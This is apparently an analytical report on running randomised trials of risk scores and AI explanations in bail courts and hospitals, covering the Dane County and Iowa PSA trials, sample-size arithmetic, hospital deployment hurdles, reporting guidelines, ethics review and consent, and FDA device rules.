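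### Outcomes and accuracy did not improve

In the final report, 28% of defendants in the PSA arm faced a new arrest or charge before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other arm. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness, and concluded that the PSA "simply had no effect".

That claim is stronger than the data allow. If cases kept arriving at the first year's pace, the trial covered about 5,650 hearings, and the 95% confidence interval around the one-point rise would run from a fall of about 1.3 points to a rise of about 3.3. The results make a large reduction in offending very unlikely, but they are still consistent with a reduction of one point.

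Decision accuracy is a more sensitive measure, and it didn't improve either. Treating cash bail as equivalent to detention, Ben-Michael and colleagues found on the interim data that the judge's error rate was essentially unchanged. They also estimate that following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. There is therefore no reason to expect a judge to become more accurate by following the PSA more often, unless he can tell which of its recommendations to accept.

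The accuracy estimate assumes that the PSA affected defendants only through the bail decision, but it could also have affected them in two other ways. Many defendants must have heard about it at the hearing, because the commissioner usually referred to it when he announced his ruling, and an assessor often spoke up if nobody had mentioned it. The printout also influenced supervision after release. Unless the commissioner set a level himself, pretrial staff followed the recommended level in PSA cases and used their own judgement in the others. If closer supervision kept some people out of trouble, the commissioner's decisions would look better than they were. The estimate showed no improvement, so this can't have produced a false one, but it could have hidden a small decline, just as lighter supervision could have hidden a small improvement.

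Hanson thought the PSA improved his decisions and called it "the best tool I have". In December 2019, before the final data were in, Greiner asked him what he would say if the printout had no effect on offending, missed court dates or time in jail. He said he would be "astonished". He could not tell from experience whether the printout had an effect, because a commissioner sees each defendant under only one condition and rarely follows the case to its end.

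### Why outcomes may not have changed

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores.

Selective labels weaken this evidence. The commissioner demanded cash bail from many high scorers, so those he considered safe or who could pay were more likely to get out. If the high scorers who got out were also more reliable than those who stayed in jail, the PSA would look less accurate than it was.

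The other explanation is that bail itself hardly affects behaviour. The previous section's estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the decision comes from this explanation. If the estimate is right, the trial had almost no chance of finding a benefit. The printout brought a net 5.6% of decisions into line with the recommendation. By the previous section's arithmetic, that would have cut new offences by only about 0.3 points, even if every change helped.

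In a trial, AI explanations could still help a court with a weak score if they show the judge when the score is wrong. Where bail has little effect on behaviour, giving the judge better information won't do much to reduce offending, though it could still spare people needless cash bail.

A third possibility is contamination, in which Hanson applied what he learned from the PSA in every case. Griffin and colleagues do not list this possibility in their summary.

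### Testing the reasons separately

Dane County could have tested the effect of showing the reasons with a small change to its procedure. The assessors would have printed the scores and the recommendation in every case, but the criminal history behind them only in even-numbered cases. The case numbers, software and staff would have stayed the same.

If the history accounts for half of the printout's effect on agreement, adding it to the scores and recommendation would raise agreement from 72.7% to 75.5%. By the formula in the previous section, detecting that increase would take about 3,850 hearings per arm, or nearly three and a half years of Dane County's cases. If the history accounts for only a quarter of the effect, it would take more than thirteen years. The decision is known the same day, so the trial needs no follow-up, but agreement shows only that the judge paid attention to the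 reasons. A study of accuracy would also need outcomes, and probably more cases.

It is also hard to withhold the reasons for a score this simple. The commissioner could find much of the criminal history on the computer in front of him, and anyone who knows how the points are assigned can use that history to work out the reasons. An opaque model would allow a cleaner comparison of decisions with and without explanations, because the judge couldn't reconstruct its reasons from the file.

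A plan for Salt Lake County, Utah, came closer to this design. According to Greiner and Griffin, the county had used a local risk assessment for five years and would give judges the PSA in every case, adding defendants' answers from a pretrial interview in randomly chosen cases. This would have measured the effect of adding information to the score. But the interview answers would give the judge more information about the defendant, perhaps about work or family, without explaining why the PSA gave the score it did.

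It is unclear whether the Salt Lake County trial took place. The same plan included three ordinary trials elsewhere in Utah, comparing use of the PSA with no PSA. In 2020, Greiner and colleagues wrote that the lab had started three trials in "another state" that randomised people instead of cases. These could well be the ordinary Utah trials, but the report doesn't name the state or mention Salt Lake County.

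### How the Iowa trials ended

In January 2018, Polk County, Iowa, began a trial much like Dane County's, and Linn County planned to follow. Two more counties used the PSA without a randomised study. The trial design called for two years of randomisation and two years of follow-up, so full results would have been available in 2022 at the earliest.

The Iowa House voted to stop the PSA after about four months. Sostaric reported in *House Bill Would End Pretrial Risk Assessments for Iowa Defendants* that the ban was part of a justice system budget bill that passed 56 to 40. Gary Worthan, the Republican who argued for the ban, said he worried about the release of people who commit major crimes. He also objected that legislators were "not privy to the computer program that runs this particular process". Mary Wolfe, a Democrat, replied that people released through the PSA often had more supervision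 than those who paid a bail bondsman. Supporters of the PSA added that it kept poor defendants from staying in jail for lack of money.

Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed the immediate ban but ordered the pilot to end on 31 December 2018. She wrote that Iowa should study ways to create a fairer system, and that new legislation could authorise the PSA if the data supported it. Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* pointed out that the researchers needed four years of data, far more than her deadline allowed. Linn County, which had waited until the bill was settled, started in July with at most six months to run.

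The researchers had to report in December anyway, and in *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) they wrote that they could draw no useful conclusion about the PSA. Only 5,233 of more than 9,000 cases in Polk County had finished, and only 518 of nearly 1,200 in Linn County. The finished cases were also unusual, since a case that ends within months probably involves a lighter charge and a shorter criminal record. Only one defendant in Linn County's finished cases had missed a court date.

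In the early results from Polk County, 20.5% of defendants with the PSA had a new arrest, compared with 17.9% of those without it, a difference that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Defendants with the PSA also spent 2.2 fewer days in jail on average. Both opponents and supporters of the PSA could have found a result to quote. The researchers did not endorse either result, because the cases were unrepresentative and they had tested several outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. They had also worked so quickly that they replaced their first report after 18 days to fix problems in the data. They asked the state to let the trial finish.

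A 2019 Iowa law barred courts from using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from 1 July of that year until the legislature specifically authorised it. Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts* quotes the law. Worthan told the House that some colleagues were concerned about "the transparency of the process". Marti Anderson, a Democrat, answered that court staff presented the assessments in open court.

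The objection is odd because the score uses nine published factors and anyone can work it out by hand. It may have been about something else, such as how the developers chose the points. *Bleeding Heartland*, a political blog that opposed the law, blames the bail bond industry, which loses business when courts release more people without bail. It cites lobbying by Iowa's largest bail bond company and the owner's larger donations to Republicans in 2018. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove why anyone voted as they did. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond industry, so the Dane County trial had no such opponent.

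Stopping the trial early also made the PSA harder to defend. The Iowa director of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that wanted the programme to continue, said he had looked for data to justify an extension and that the Harvard study had "failed to provide that data". A researcher in this position could agree with legislators in advance on what an early report will contain. It could include changes in judges' decisions, for instance, which can be measured within months, but not reoffending, which takes longer to measure.

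### What another court trial would face

The people who ran Dane County's bail system had asked for the test. Iowa's courts and several state agencies had also agreed to one, but the PSA depended on corrections staff who answered to the governor, and the legislature could ban it. A university lab would therefore need support from whoever controls the budget and the staff, as well as from the judges. That support would have to last for years, possibly through an election, before the trial produced results.

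Courts also have few people who make the same decision, so Dane County's results come mainly from Hanson's decisions. The lab hoped to broaden the evidence by running similar trials in other counties and combining the results. But each new county has its own bail law, lawyers and databases, and the researchers have to negotiate access again.

Judges are free to ignore what researchers give them. The PSA printouts were also available to the Dane County judges who reviewed bail later in a case, but few of them looked at the printouts. The Iowa judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 83% of PSA cases in Linn County and 58% in Polk County. Researchers can randomise whether a judge receives an explanation, but they can't make the judge read it. If half the judges never read it, the average effect halves and the study needs about four times as many cases. Recording whether judges open the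 explanation would at least help to show whether it failed because they didn't read it.

Even a simple outcome such as a new arrest can be hard to find in the records. Dane County's researchers had to combine databases from the courts, the district attorney, the jail and the assessors. No identifier linked them all, so they matched people by details such as name and date of birth. Wisconsin's 72 counties share prosecutors' files only for casework, so the researchers could miss an arrest in another county if it never led to charges. From 2018, the state also removed dismissed cases and acquittals from its online court records after two years, which is how long the trial followed each defendant. In Polk County, about 1,300 of 9,000 cases failed to match the state court database at first, and a second attempt matched all but about 100.

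Most of these gaps should affect both arms equally, so they make an effect harder to detect without creating a false one. Iowa was an exception. Its court recorded only in the PSA arm which defendants had posted bail before the hearing, so the researchers could identify these ineligible cases only in that arm. A lab can catch such problems by asking for a sample of both arms' data before the trial starts.

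Finally, few people in the legal system are used to randomised trials, and nobody involved in Dane County's system had taken part in one before. Griffin and colleagues call the county's willingness to test its own practice "admirable, and rare", and the lab wrote in its interim report that its attempts to set up trials in other counties had gone differently in many ways. Judges may object to a trial because they believe in the tool and don't want to give it up in half of all cases, or because they distrust it and don't want to use it in any. Dane County's officials agreed to a trial after two years of meetings, and the tool was new to their court. A lab that wants to withhold explanations judges already rely on may find it harder to get agreement.

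## Running a trial in a hospital

A hospital makes far more decisions than a bail court, and its staff often learn within days whether a diagnosis was right. But a trial is harder to set up in a hospital. In Dane County, a clerk could hand the commissioner a sheet of paper, while a sepsis prediction has to be computed from live patient records and reach the doctor's screen before the doctor decides. An outside lab therefore needs a clinical sponsor, a data agreement, a link to the electronic health record, a period in which the model runs without showing clinicians its output, staff who know how to use the tool, and any review and consent the law requires.

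### Getting the tool in front of clinicians

The sponsor is a clinician who works in the hospital, wants the answer and can persuade colleagues to take part. Existing contacts help, but recruitment can still be slow. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed Australian intensive-care staff about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. They started recruiting with current and former collaborators, and still took from February to July 2024 to complete 14 interviews of an hour or less. A trial needs many more people to take part for much longer.

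A newcomer also competes with established groups. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials. Companies had developed the tool in 47 of them and academic teams in 35. Wuhan University and three companies ran 24 of the 37 trials in gastroenterology, the specialty with the most trials.

Past records are enough to build a model, but the data agreement for a trial must also let the lab read records as staff create them, send results back and change what clinicians see. Even the access to past records can be extensive. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) used two years of alerts from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering 247,648 patients, with 2,689 features for each alert. Most of that team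 worked at Vanderbilt, whereas an outside lab would have to negotiate for the same data.

The link to the health record collects the patient's data, runs the model and displays the result. For a trial of explanations, it also needs a switch that shows or hides the explanation in each case, and a log of what each doctor saw. Published trials give a lab little help in estimating the work of building this link. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of trials, nearly all of them of AI that generates text. Only 21 fully described how the tool fitted into the trial setting, including the hardware and software it required.

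None of the 72 reports to which the question applied fully explained how the team handled poor-quality or missing data. This matters especially for explanations because a model may fill in an average value when a blood test hasn't come back, and the doctor could then see an explanation based on a result that nobody measured.

In the silent period, the lab runs the model on current patients, hides the output from staff and compares the predictions with what happens. Han and colleagues recall a widely used sepsis model that performed "substantially worse" than its developer had reported and overwhelmed clinicians with wrong or irrelevant alerts. A silent period can catch such a failure before any doctor sees an alert. The lab also learns how many eligible cases arrive each month and how many the model gets wrong, which determines how long a study of overreliance would take. The lab can check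 the explanations too, since Rahman and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods can give quite different reasons after a small change in the input.

A model can pass all of these checks and still make no difference. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. On past calls, the tool recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. A randomised trial confirmed the tool's performance but found no significant difference between dispatchers who received its alerts and those who didn't. Although the dispatchers knew how well the tool had performed, they rarely acted adequately on its alerts.

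Telling staff that a tool is accurate is not enough training. If only the explanation arm of a trial learns how to question the model's output, the trial measures the combined effect of that training and the explanations. Both arms should get the same general training, and the only additional instruction for the explanation arm should be how to read the explanations.

Once the trial starts, the tool competes with other alerts for staff attention. At Vanderbilt, 139 types of alert appeared almost three million times in two years, or about 4,100 times a day, and staff accepted 12.3% of them. A doctor who dismisses an alert within a second won't read the explanation below it.

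Follow-up needs to last long enough for the novelty to wear off. Rahman and colleagues interviewed intensive-care staff, who said that explanations help to establish trust in a new tool but matter less as users learn how reliable it is. But the staff were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly.

Clinicians' need for explanations can also grow as they use a tool. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a team developing a tool that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. To one team member's surprise, clinicians did not demand detailed explanations. They relied on a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second window, and each new version of the tool made them reconsider what explanations they needed. In 2022, Lucic and colleagues planned a longitudinal study of explanations about image quality in clinics, but it is unclear whether they ever reported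 results.

### The trials that exist

Hospitals have nevertheless run many trials of AI. *Beyond the Growth* counts 596 registered AI trials in 62 countries between 2011 and 2025. New registrations averaged 10 a year from 2017 to 2019 and 96 a year from 2020 to 2024. A registered trial may not have finished, and reviews of published results find far fewer trials.

Two recent reviews add to those by Han and colleagues and by Ko and colleagues. For *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) looked for trials with real patients in ordinary care. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) covers heart and circulatory disease. The four reviews overlap, so their counts can't be added together.

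| Review | Type of trial | Search ended | Trials | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | AI in clinical practice | November 2023 | 86 | Median of 359 patients |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | AI in real-world care | January 2026 | 54 | From 20 people to 288,832 clinical interactions |
| Ong and colleagues | AI in cardiovascular care | April 2026 | 31 | Median of 455 patients |
| Ko and colleagues | Generative AI for medical purposes | April 2026 | 73 | Median of 100 participants |

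Of the 86 trials in the review by Han and colleagues, 53 took place in the United States or China, and 54 at a single centre. The cardiovascular trials were more often run at several centres (18 of 31).

Most trials are much too small to isolate the effect of an explanation. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in correct decisions from 70% to 73% takes about 3,550 cases per arm. The median trial in the largest review has about a tenth of that number across all its arms. A few trials are very large, but their patient counts can be misleading. The cardiovascular review covers 1.69 million patients, of whom 1.55 million come from a single British trial of AI stethoscopes. That trial randomised groups rather than individual patients, so it contains much less information than 1.55 million independent cases would.

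The choice of outcome is also an obstacle. Explanations are meant to improve clinical decision-making, but only 7 of the 86 trials had it as their main outcome. In one, showing oncologists a prediction of a patient's risk of death led to more conversations about serious illness. In another, flagging patients with an irregular heartbeat and a high risk of stroke did not increase anticoagulant prescriptions. Another 46 measured diagnostic performance, often the detection of growths during a colonoscopy.

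Ceccarelli and colleagues found a different mix. Of 54 tools, 22 interacted directly with users, for instance by coaching patients with a chronic disease, and only 15 predicted outcomes or supported clinicians' decisions. These 15 had less consistent results than the other tools, and how well they worked depended on how they fitted into the hospital's workflow.

### No live trial of the explanation turned up

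Searches of the literature up to 2026 found no trial in live care that showed the AI's prediction in both arms and randomised whether an explanation came with it. The searches did not query trial registries directly, so such a trial may be registered or under way.

The reviews would not necessarily reveal a trial that compared AI with an explanation against AI without one. Han and colleagues have no category for that comparison. They sort their trials into AI against a clinician, AI against routine care, and clinicians with AI against clinicians without it. They also excluded linear risk scores, which are among the easiest models to explain. Ceccarelli and colleagues looked only for comparisons with ordinary care or another approach without AI, so their search would have missed such a trial. Among the cardiovascular trials, 87% had two arms, and most compared AI with usual care.

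The closest registered study is *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, a randomised experiment with physicians and medical students. It measures how closely their estimates match the AI's and whether they choose the parts of an electrocardiogram that the explanation highlights. It also records false positives, false negatives, referrals for more tests and the time each diagnosis takes. These outcomes would suit a live trial, but the participation of students suggests that the cases are recorded and that no patient's treatment depends on the answers.

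*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for prospective studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. It also recommends that these studies record when clinicians override the AI and whether they accept its advice too readily.

### Why hospitals test the whole package

A hospital deciding whether to buy or keep a tool wants to know whether patients do better with it. It can find out by comparing the complete tool with usual care. Testing the tool's parts separately does not help the hospital decide unless it can buy them separately. The British stethoscope trial, which is typical, tested the device together with training and implementation and found no significant effect on new diagnoses of heart failure. Even a significant effect would not have shown how much the training had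 contributed.

Testing whether an explanation helps can take far more cases than testing whether the prediction helps. In an offline test of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with an explanation added. If a live trial had the same underlying rates, it would need about 730 cases per arm to show that the prediction helps, and about 25,700 to show that the explanation adds anything. A hospital that agreed to the first study would have to run it about 35 times as long to detect a gain of less than one percentage point. Dropping the arm without AI would reduce the total number of cases, but each remaining arm would still need about 25,700.

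### What a trial of the whole tool leaves unknown

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an insulin-dosing tool that Zhongshan Hospital deployed in December 2022. The tool gives clinicians a recommended dose and the reasons for it in real time. A trial of the whole package would not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recommended doses. The team compared the AI with and without explanations only offline, using eight clinicians and the records of forty patients.

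An ordinary trial of the deployed tool, in which half the patients had doctors who used it, would not show whether the explanation helped. A natural outcome to measure would be the share of time that a patient's blood sugar stays within the target range, which other AI dosing systems have improved in trials. Say the share is 55% without the tool and 62% with it. The recommended dose alone could have raised the share to 60%, with the explanation adding the other two points. The same result could also occur if the dose alone raised the share to 65% and the explanation lowered it by three points because it gave doctors reasons to reject good advice.

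Comparing doctors who opened the explanation with those who didn't would not show whether explanations help. A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, described clicking for an explanation only when the prediction conflicted with their own feeling about the patient. If doctors generally do this, they will open explanations in cases where they disagree with the model, which are probably harder than average. They could make more mistakes in those cases even if every explanation helped.

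The Copenhagen trial has the opposite problem, because its tool gave no explanation. The dispatchers could not see which part of a call had triggered an alert or how confident the tool was. Amann and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the dispatchers' lack of trust. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the tool also produced many false alarms, which alone could have caused the distrust. Some of these researchers had also initiated the technology, and their conclusions about explanations come from workshops and analysis, not from comparing decisions made with and without explanations.

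A follow-up trial could show whether explanations help dispatchers. Dispatchers would receive every alert from the tool, and a computer would randomly decide whether each alert included the words that triggered it. The researchers would measure whether the dispatcher followed up and how quickly the caller began chest compressions. Speed matters because reading an explanation takes time, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions.

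Such a trial would need a busy emergency service. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests, and detecting a rise to 80% would take about 1,090 arrests per arm. Because fewer than 1% of emergency calls are about a cardiac arrest, each arm would need more than 109,000 calls. A trial that measured only how dispatchers respond to alerts could be much smaller, but it would have to count responses to true and false alarms separately, since an explanation that makes dispatchers follow every alert could waste their time without saving anyone.

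### When the tool changes before the trial ends

The tool being tested may change during a trial that lasts several years, as developers correct errors, hospitals change their record systems, and doctors adopt new treatments. Vanderbilt's daily log of changes to its alerts shows that such changes are ordinary. In August 2020, on a ward for women who had already given birth, the hospital stopped showing an alert about certain painkillers in pregnancy. That December, it stopped a flu-vaccine reminder in a psychiatric day programme. Both changes are sensible, but either would alter which cases entered a trial of those alerts.

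Randomisation gives some protection against changes during the trial. If the two arms run at the same time and a change reaches both on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but the result is an average over several versions of the tool. The danger is greater when a ward works with explanations one month and without them the next. If a new sepsis guideline arrives in an explanation month, its effect could be mistaken for that of the explanations.

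The simplest approach is to freeze the model, the explanation method and the screen until the trial ends, so that the result applies to one clearly defined tool. However, the hospital may no longer use that tool when the result appears, and a frozen model can become less accurate as patients and treatments change. Freezing also prevents the team from acting on what it learns during the trial. The cerebral palsy project improved its explanations by watching clinicians use them, which a freeze from the first day would have prevented. A lab can reduce this problem by finishing such development before randomisation begins, but it still needs a rule for stopping or correcting a model that turns out to be dangerous.

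Planned updates keep the tool closer to what the hospital would use. The lab decides in advance when it may update the model and what tests a new version has to pass, and it records which version produced each prediction. Updates also make the estimate for each version less precise. Suppose a trial has enough cases to detect a 3-point effect, but the lab updates the model three times at equal intervals. Each of the four versions then has a quarter of the cases, and the trial can reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more for any one of them. The overall estimate keeps its precision, but it would be hard to interpret if explanations helped with an early, error-prone version and made no difference with a better one.

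A third approach is to test the interface. The lab fixes how the explanation looks (for example, a list of the three strongest reasons) and when it appears, but lets the hospital update the model. Both arms always use the same current model. This works well for measuring the incremental effect, and the result may remain useful after the original model is replaced. However, it assumes that a list of three reasons is the same treatment whichever model produces it. A new model may give reasons that are less accurate or harder to understand in the same format, so the lab would need to save the explanations and check their quality after every update.

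Updating the model during a trial can also hide a benefit of explanations. At Vanderbilt, Liu and colleagues used explanations to find out when staff were likely to reject an alert, but never showed the explanations to clinicians. Their method produced 96 helpful suggestions for better alert rules, which could have eliminated 9.3% of the alerts. If a team used explanations this way to improve a model during a trial, doctors in both arms would get the better model. The trial would correctly measure the effect of showing doctors the explanations, but would miss the benefit of using them to improve the model.

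### What researchers have to report

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, addresses some of these problems. It requires researchers to state which version of the algorithm they used, and its guidance recommends reporting whether, how and why the version changed during the trial. Researchers must also state whether people helped handle the input data and what expertise that required, specify the system's output, and explain how the output contributed to decisions. That explanation includes the training users received and any difference between how the protocol expected them to make decisions and how they actually made them.

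Few trials of generative AI meet these requirements. Ko and colleagues reviewed 74 reports and counted an item as covered only if the report addressed every part of it. By that standard, 17 reports covered the system's version, 25 covered human involvement, and 27 covered the system's errors. Only 9 cited CONSORT-AI.

Even full compliance would not show whether an explanation had been useful, because no item covers explanations separately. A researcher could describe one as part of the output without recording whether anyone opened it. DECIDE-AI, a companion guideline for small, early studies in live care, covers users in more detail. Under it, researchers report how the system presents its output, how often users agreed with its advice and why they departed from it. They also report usability and learning curves, meaning how performance changes as users gain experience. Those items would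 suit a pilot study that settles the design of an explanation before a larger trial.

When a tool writes its explanations in ordinary language, the researcher also has to save the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the language model), the settings that control how the model generates text, and the text that appeared in each case. Without these records, the researcher can't know what doctors read, because a hospital could keep the same model version throughout a trial and still change every explanation by editing one line of the prompt. Ko and colleagues point out that CONSORT-AI leaves out the system prompt and the settings.

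## Ethics review, consent and permission to test

A hospital or court usually needs approval from people outside the ward or courtroom to run a trial. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people, must approve most such studies. A device regulator may also have authority over a medical tool. How closely the board examines a study depends on whether the research subjects are the professionals whose decisions the researcher records, the people those decisions affect, or both.

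### The doctor, the patient or both

The Common Rule is the main set of US federal regulations on research with people, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is one of the agencies that apply it. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or uses private information that identifies them, such as a medical record.

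Changing someone's surroundings for research counts as an intervention. A researcher who turns an AI's explanations on and off on a doctor's sepsis display, and records what the doctor orders, therefore makes the doctor a research subject. The patient is also a subject if the researcher uses records that identify them. The patient may still be a subject if the names are removed, because the trial could affect their treatment and an ethics board might count that as an intervention. The same reasoning applies to a judge and a defendant.

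If doctors decide old cases with the names removed, the doctors are the only research subjects, and the ethics review is light. In a live trial, the ethics board must also protect patients who may not know that a computer is choosing what their doctor sees.

### Exempt, expedited or full review

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A trial funded only with private money may fall outside it, although many universities review all their research to the same standard.

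Some low-risk studies are exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers brief, harmless experiments in which adults agree in advance to take part and answer in speech, in writing or on a recording. A vignette study can qualify if the answers are anonymous or would not harm participants if leaked. A judge's answers could damage the judge's reputation, so anonymity is safer. If the researcher identifies participants, a board member has to check the privacy protections.

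A placebo explanation deceives participants, so the study stays exempt only if they agree beforehand to take part in research that may mislead them about its nature or purpose. A researcher can ask for this agreement without revealing which explanations are fake.

A live trial doesn't qualify for exemption, because every subject's involvement has to fit an exempt category. The patient hasn't agreed to take part, and an order for antibiotics is a treatment decision rather than an answer to a researcher's question.

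The next level is expedited review, in which the board's chair or an experienced member can approve a study without a meeting but cannot reject it. The study must pose no more than minimal risk and be of a type on the government's list. A trial that changes what professionals see during live decisions may not match any type on the list, so a lab should plan for full review. Full review requires a meeting attended by most of the board, including at least one member whose main concerns are nonscientific, and approval by a majority of those present. The board must then review the study again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains.

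Boards count only the risks that the research adds, not the danger that sepsis already poses to a patient. HHS also tells boards to disregard long-range effects on public policy, so a board shouldn't reject a bail trial because courts might later misuse its results.

Once a study has approval, the researcher needs the board's agreement before changing it, except to remove an immediate hazard. This affects the choice in the previous section between freezing a model and updating it. A lab that updates its model may have to pause for approval each time unless its original application describes the updates and how they will be tested.

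### Waiving consent for the sepsis trial

A lab can ask doctors for consent. Their employer shouldn't press them to agree, and those who refuse can keep using the hospital's usual screen. Asking patients is much harder, partly because the trial could need about 13,000 of them by the earlier calculation. Many would also be too ill to discuss a study when the alert appeared, and leaving them out would remove the cases in which a fast, correct decision matters most.

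HHS lets a board waive consent if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- the researcher could not practicably do it without the waiver
- any identifiable information has to stay identifiable for the study to work
- the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights or welfare
- subjects will get more information afterwards where appropriate

The number of patients and the urgency support the second condition. The first condition, minimal risk, is harder to meet. It requires that the harm expected from the research be no more likely or serious than that of daily life or a routine examination. Every doctor in the trial would see the AI's prediction, and only the explanation would vary, so a board could reasonably find the added risk small. But if the lab tells the funder that explanations will save many lives, the board may ask why half the patients should go without them.

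The lab can answer that the difference between the arms is likely to be small and could favor either one, given Haag's pooled results and the risk of overreliance. A monitoring plan with a rule for stopping early would protect patients if that expectation were wrong.

### Consent in a bail court

A defendant in a three-minute hearing has little time to consider a study and may fear that refusing will annoy the judge. Asking everyone for consent would also limit the sample to people who felt able to agree.

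The minimal-risk condition is harder to meet in court, because the possible harm is a night or a month in jail. The lab could argue, as in the hospital, that the judge has the score in both arms and that nobody knows which screen leads to more wrongful detentions. Another waiver, which has no minimal-risk condition, covers studies of "public benefit or service programs" that state or local officials run or approve. Supervision before trial might count as a service, but a ruling on someone's liberty is hard to describe that way.

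It is easier to tell people about a study than to give them a real choice about taking part. According to Law360, the Dane County project manager said that defendants were made aware they were taking part in the study, but this does not mean they were free to refuse. They could know about the study without knowing whether the commissioner had a printout in their own case.

### People in jail awaiting a hearing

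Federal rules give prisoners extra protection as research subjects. HHS's *Subpart C* (1978) defines a prisoner as anyone involuntarily confined in a penal institution, including people "detained pending arraignment, trial, or sentencing". The definition therefore covers someone brought from a cell to a bail hearing, even if the judge releases them that day.

The rules bind only research that HHS conducts or supports. They would cover a bail trial funded by the National Institutes of Health, which is part of HHS, but wouldn't automatically cover one funded by a private foundation. When the rules apply, the board must include a prisoner or someone with the background to represent prisoners. It must also make seven findings, including that non-prisoner volunteers would accept similar risks and that taking part won't affect parole. Each prisoner must be told in advance that taking part won't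 affect parole, even if consent is waived.

In research on prisoners, the researcher must choose the control group at random unless they justify another method in writing. The rule is meant to prevent favouritism by guards or other prisoners, which is surprising given the dispute about whether randomising is fair.

The study also has to fit a permitted category. One covers the causes, effects and processes of incarceration, if the study poses minimal risk and no more than inconvenience. A board might accept that leaving out the AI's explanations adds little risk, or might object that a wrongful detention is far worse than an inconvenience. Another category covers practices that are likely to improve the subjects' health or well-being. If a study in this category has a control group that may not benefit, HHS must consult experts and publish a notice before the study can go ahead.

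The ordinary exemptions are also narrower for prisoners. Under the 2018 rule, they apply only if the study is aimed at a broader population and includes prisoners incidentally, as a survey of the general public could, so a study of people in jail would not be exempt.

These protections can also apply to a hospital study, because a patient may go to jail during it. HHS guidance from 2003 tells researchers to report this immediately. If the board hasn't approved the study under the prisoner rules, the researcher must stop contacting the patient and collecting identifiable information about them, unless staying in the study is in the patient's interest.

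Losing the records of everyone in jail could ruin the comparison in a bail trial. If explanations lead the judge to detain fewer people, the two arms would lose different numbers and kinds of people, so the remaining cases would no longer be comparable. The lab should therefore get approval under the prisoner rules before the first hearing. A hospital lab could do the same, or accept a few lost records if its follow-up lasts only days.

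### When hiding the reasons could turn software into a device

A hospital tool may be a medical device regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but device law doesn't apply to a bail score because it has no medical purpose. Congress has excluded some software that supports clinicians, and whether a tool qualifies for the exclusion depends partly on its explanations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document issued in January, gives the FDA's current interpretation.

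To stay outside the definition of a device, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

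Under the fourth criterion, hiding the explanation from the control arm could turn unregulated software into a device if doctors need that explanation to review the basis for a recommendation. Under the guidance, this legal risk applies to some tools but not others.

The sepsis alert avoids this problem because it is a device in both arms. FDA (2026) lists an alert for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis among its examples of devices. It considers the alert a specific diagnostic output that supports an urgent decision, and it assumes that a professional probably won't have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. Adding a list of reasons therefore doesn't change the alert's status. A tool that highlights parts of an X-ray is also a device in both arms, because analysing an image fails the first criterion.

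The danger also applies to slower decisions based on the written record. In another FDA example, software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options. The decision isn't urgent, but the software is still a device, partly because the doctor gets no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A control screen that gives no reasons could lack the same information, which would count towards treating it as a device.

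This example doesn't prove that removing the reasons would be enough. The software also doesn't properly disclose its inputs or describe its development data in enough detail, and FDA bases its conclusion on all three problems together. The guidance also lets developers use other methods to make a recommendation reviewable. A lab could keep the inputs, missing values and a plain description of the algorithm in both arms, and hide only the model's weight for each input in one arm. This lowers the legal risk but makes the two arms more alike, so the trial measures the effect of showing the weights rather than the effect of explanations in general.

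| Tool | Status with reasons | Status without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent sepsis alert | Device | Device |
| Software that highlights parts of an X-ray | Device | Device |
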